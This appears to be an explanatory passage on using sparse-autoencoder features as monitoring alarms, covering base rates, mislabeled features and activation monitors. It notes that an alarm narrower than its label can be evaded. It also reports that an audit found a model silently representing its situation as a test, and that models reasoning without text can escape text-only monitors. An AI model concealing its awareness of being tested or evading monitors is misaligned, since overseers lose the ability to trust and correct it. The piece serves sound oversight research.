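
1. There are 1,000 targets, and the feature fires on 900 of them.
2. There are 999,000 other images, and the feature fires on 19,980 of them.
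3. Only 900 of the 20,880 alarms are correct, or 4.3%.

In general, if a share $t$ of the images are targets, and the feature fires on a share $r$ of targets and a share $q$ of other images, the share of correct alarms is

$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,t}{r\,t + q\,(1-t)}$$

In a test collection where half of the images are targets, 98% of the same feature's alarms would be correct. If only one image in 1,000 were a target, the feature could fire on at most 0.09% of the other images for half of its alarms to be correct.

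A feature like this is still useful for choosing which images people should review. Reviewers would find a target in about one of every 23 flagged images, compared with one in 1,000 without the feature. But the feature would be a poor basis for automatically blocking images or accusing users.

### The images an alarm misses

False alarms are a nuisance, but reviewers can see and count them. They don't see the images a feature misses, and there can be many of these when the feature's label covers more than the feature detects.

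Suppose the feature in the example has the name "weapon", but it actually responds to guns. Its 90% success rate came from a test collection in which all the weapons were guns. In the images that the system now receives, half of the weapons are knives, and the feature fires on these no more often than on any other image:

| | All weapons are guns | Half are knives |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 460 of 1,000 |
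| False alarms | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Total alarms | 20,880 | 20,440 |

The system now misses more than half of the weapons, but the number of alarms falls by only 2%. Reviewers would find fewer weapons among the flagged images and could easily conclude that fewer weapons were coming in. Checking a random sample of the unflagged images would probably not help, because only about one in 1,800 shows a weapon. A reviewer who looked at 1,000 would have a 58% chance of finding none. Anyone who discovered that the alarm doesn't detect knives could get past it.

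An error is easier to catch when the label is narrower than the feature. If a labeler calls a feature "gun" but it also fires on power drills, reviewers will soon see drills among the flagged images and can correct the name.

An overseer can't assume that an SAE feature covers the whole category it is named after. Features are often narrower than their natural labels, because feature splitting and absorption remove members from broad categories. Only about one in 1,000 of the DINOv2 features that Olson and colleagues examined covered more than three quarters of its WordNet category, though many of the others may simply have been noisy.

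The best protection is to test the alarm separately on each kind of target, including unusual ones. In this example, a few dozen pictures of knives would reveal the problem. The overseer could then add a knife feature and sound the alarm when either feature fires, though each added feature brings its own false alarms.

### Features that predict a robot's failure

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used features to build an alarm for robot failures. They ran OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and about half of the runs failed. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the model's first-layer vectors for the camera images. A classifier used the features' average activations over the last 40 steps to predict whether the run would fail.

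A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. To find out when it no longer could, the researchers restored saved moments from failed runs and let the model continue four times from each. The point of no return was the moment after which none of these continuations succeeded. They then tested the alarm on 95 runs that the classifier had not seen:

| Alarm threshold (predicted chance of failure) | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning before the point of no return |
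|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At the strictest threshold, the alarm misses two thirds of the failures or flags them too late. These figures also come from a robot that fails half the time. If the robot failed only once in 100 runs and the alarm's error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the alarms would be timely warnings of a real failure.

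The classifier may partly be recognising hard tasks. Rogers and colleagues measured its accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is guessing). It scored 0.71 before the point of no return. But success rates ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, so a predictor given only the task would score about 0.70 over the 500 runs. Although the two scores cover somewhat different sets of runs, they are close enough that the early warnings may contain little information about how a particular attempt is going.

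The same problem affects some of the individual features. For each feature, Rogers and colleagues examined the 30 runs with the highest activation. For three features, 29 of the 30 runs failed, but all 30 involved putting two moka pots on a stove. The robot fails at that task 88% of the time, so we would expect about 26 failures even for a feature that only recognised the task.

Feature 480 is more convincing, because 29 of its 30 runs failed and the runs covered four tasks. It was usually strongly active when the robot was almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move. But in a microwave task, the automatic description of the feature was about moving a mug toward the open door, which is normal progress.

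To test the descriptions, Rogers and colleagues gave them to a vision-language model and asked it to predict which new video clips activated each feature. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they swapped descriptions between features. But for feature 850, the swapped description scored 0.95 and the feature's own scored 0.42, so an overseer who relied on its own description would have done worse than by guessing. Each test used only about 24 clips, which makes the individual scores imprecise, and the researchers treat each description as a hypothesis. They also regard the features as markers of failure, not causes, because they didn't edit any features to see whether the outcome changed.

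### Does a useful feature need a correct name?

The failure alarm did not depend on feature names, since the classifier used only the activations. The SAE also made little difference over whole runs, where a classifier using the model's original vectors had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for one using the SAE features.

This supports the view that an overseer can use a feature without knowing whether it matches a human category, as long as someone has measured its errors. Olson and colleagues provide another example. They trained one classifier on DINOv2's image vectors and another on SAE features of the same vectors, again without naming any feature:

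| Test images | Original vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2% | 66.3% |

The features helped on the difficult photographs but lowered the score by nearly nine points on the artworks. Someone who had measured only the first two rows would have had no warning of the drop in the third. Measured error rates apply to images like those in the test, but an overseer often has to deal with images that nobody anticipated.

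People tend to use a feature's name to predict how it will behave on untested inputs. If a feature is named "weapon", they expect an alarm based on it to work on a crossbow even though nobody tested one. Such expectations are reasonable when the name is correct, which is an advantage over an unnamed feature with the same error rates. But a wrong name gives people unfounded confidence about untested inputs, and they won't necessarily sense that they have misunderstood the feature, as people's misplaced confidence about DINOv2's features showed.

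When a feature is used as an alarm, its measured errors matter more than its name, provided that the tests include every important kind of target and that someone repeats them when the images change. When the name is used to explain a decision, a wrong name makes the explanation false, even if the feature had a low error rate on some test collection. Names used in explanations therefore need the harder tests with near misses and weak activations, as well as evidence that the feature affected the decision.

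### How AI companies use interpretability tools

AI companies increasingly judge interpretability tools by whether they help with a practical task. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses concrete safety problems and measures its progress on them.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to concentrate on breaking networks down into interpretable components and explaining how these interact, which is also what dictionaries are meant to do. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers who read only a model's text may miss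 more. Monitors that inspect a model's internal activations could catch some of what they miss.

One way to inspect activations is to translate them into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The method generates a new description for each vector instead of giving each feature a fixed label. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong, as a feature's label can. When the researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.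 The researchers checked such findings with independent methods.

Lindsey says that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations has become more urgent. An overseer who uses named visual features should be at least as careful as the researchers who audited Claude. The features can help the overseer decide what to investigate, but the overseer should confirm any conclusion drawn from them by other means before acting on it.
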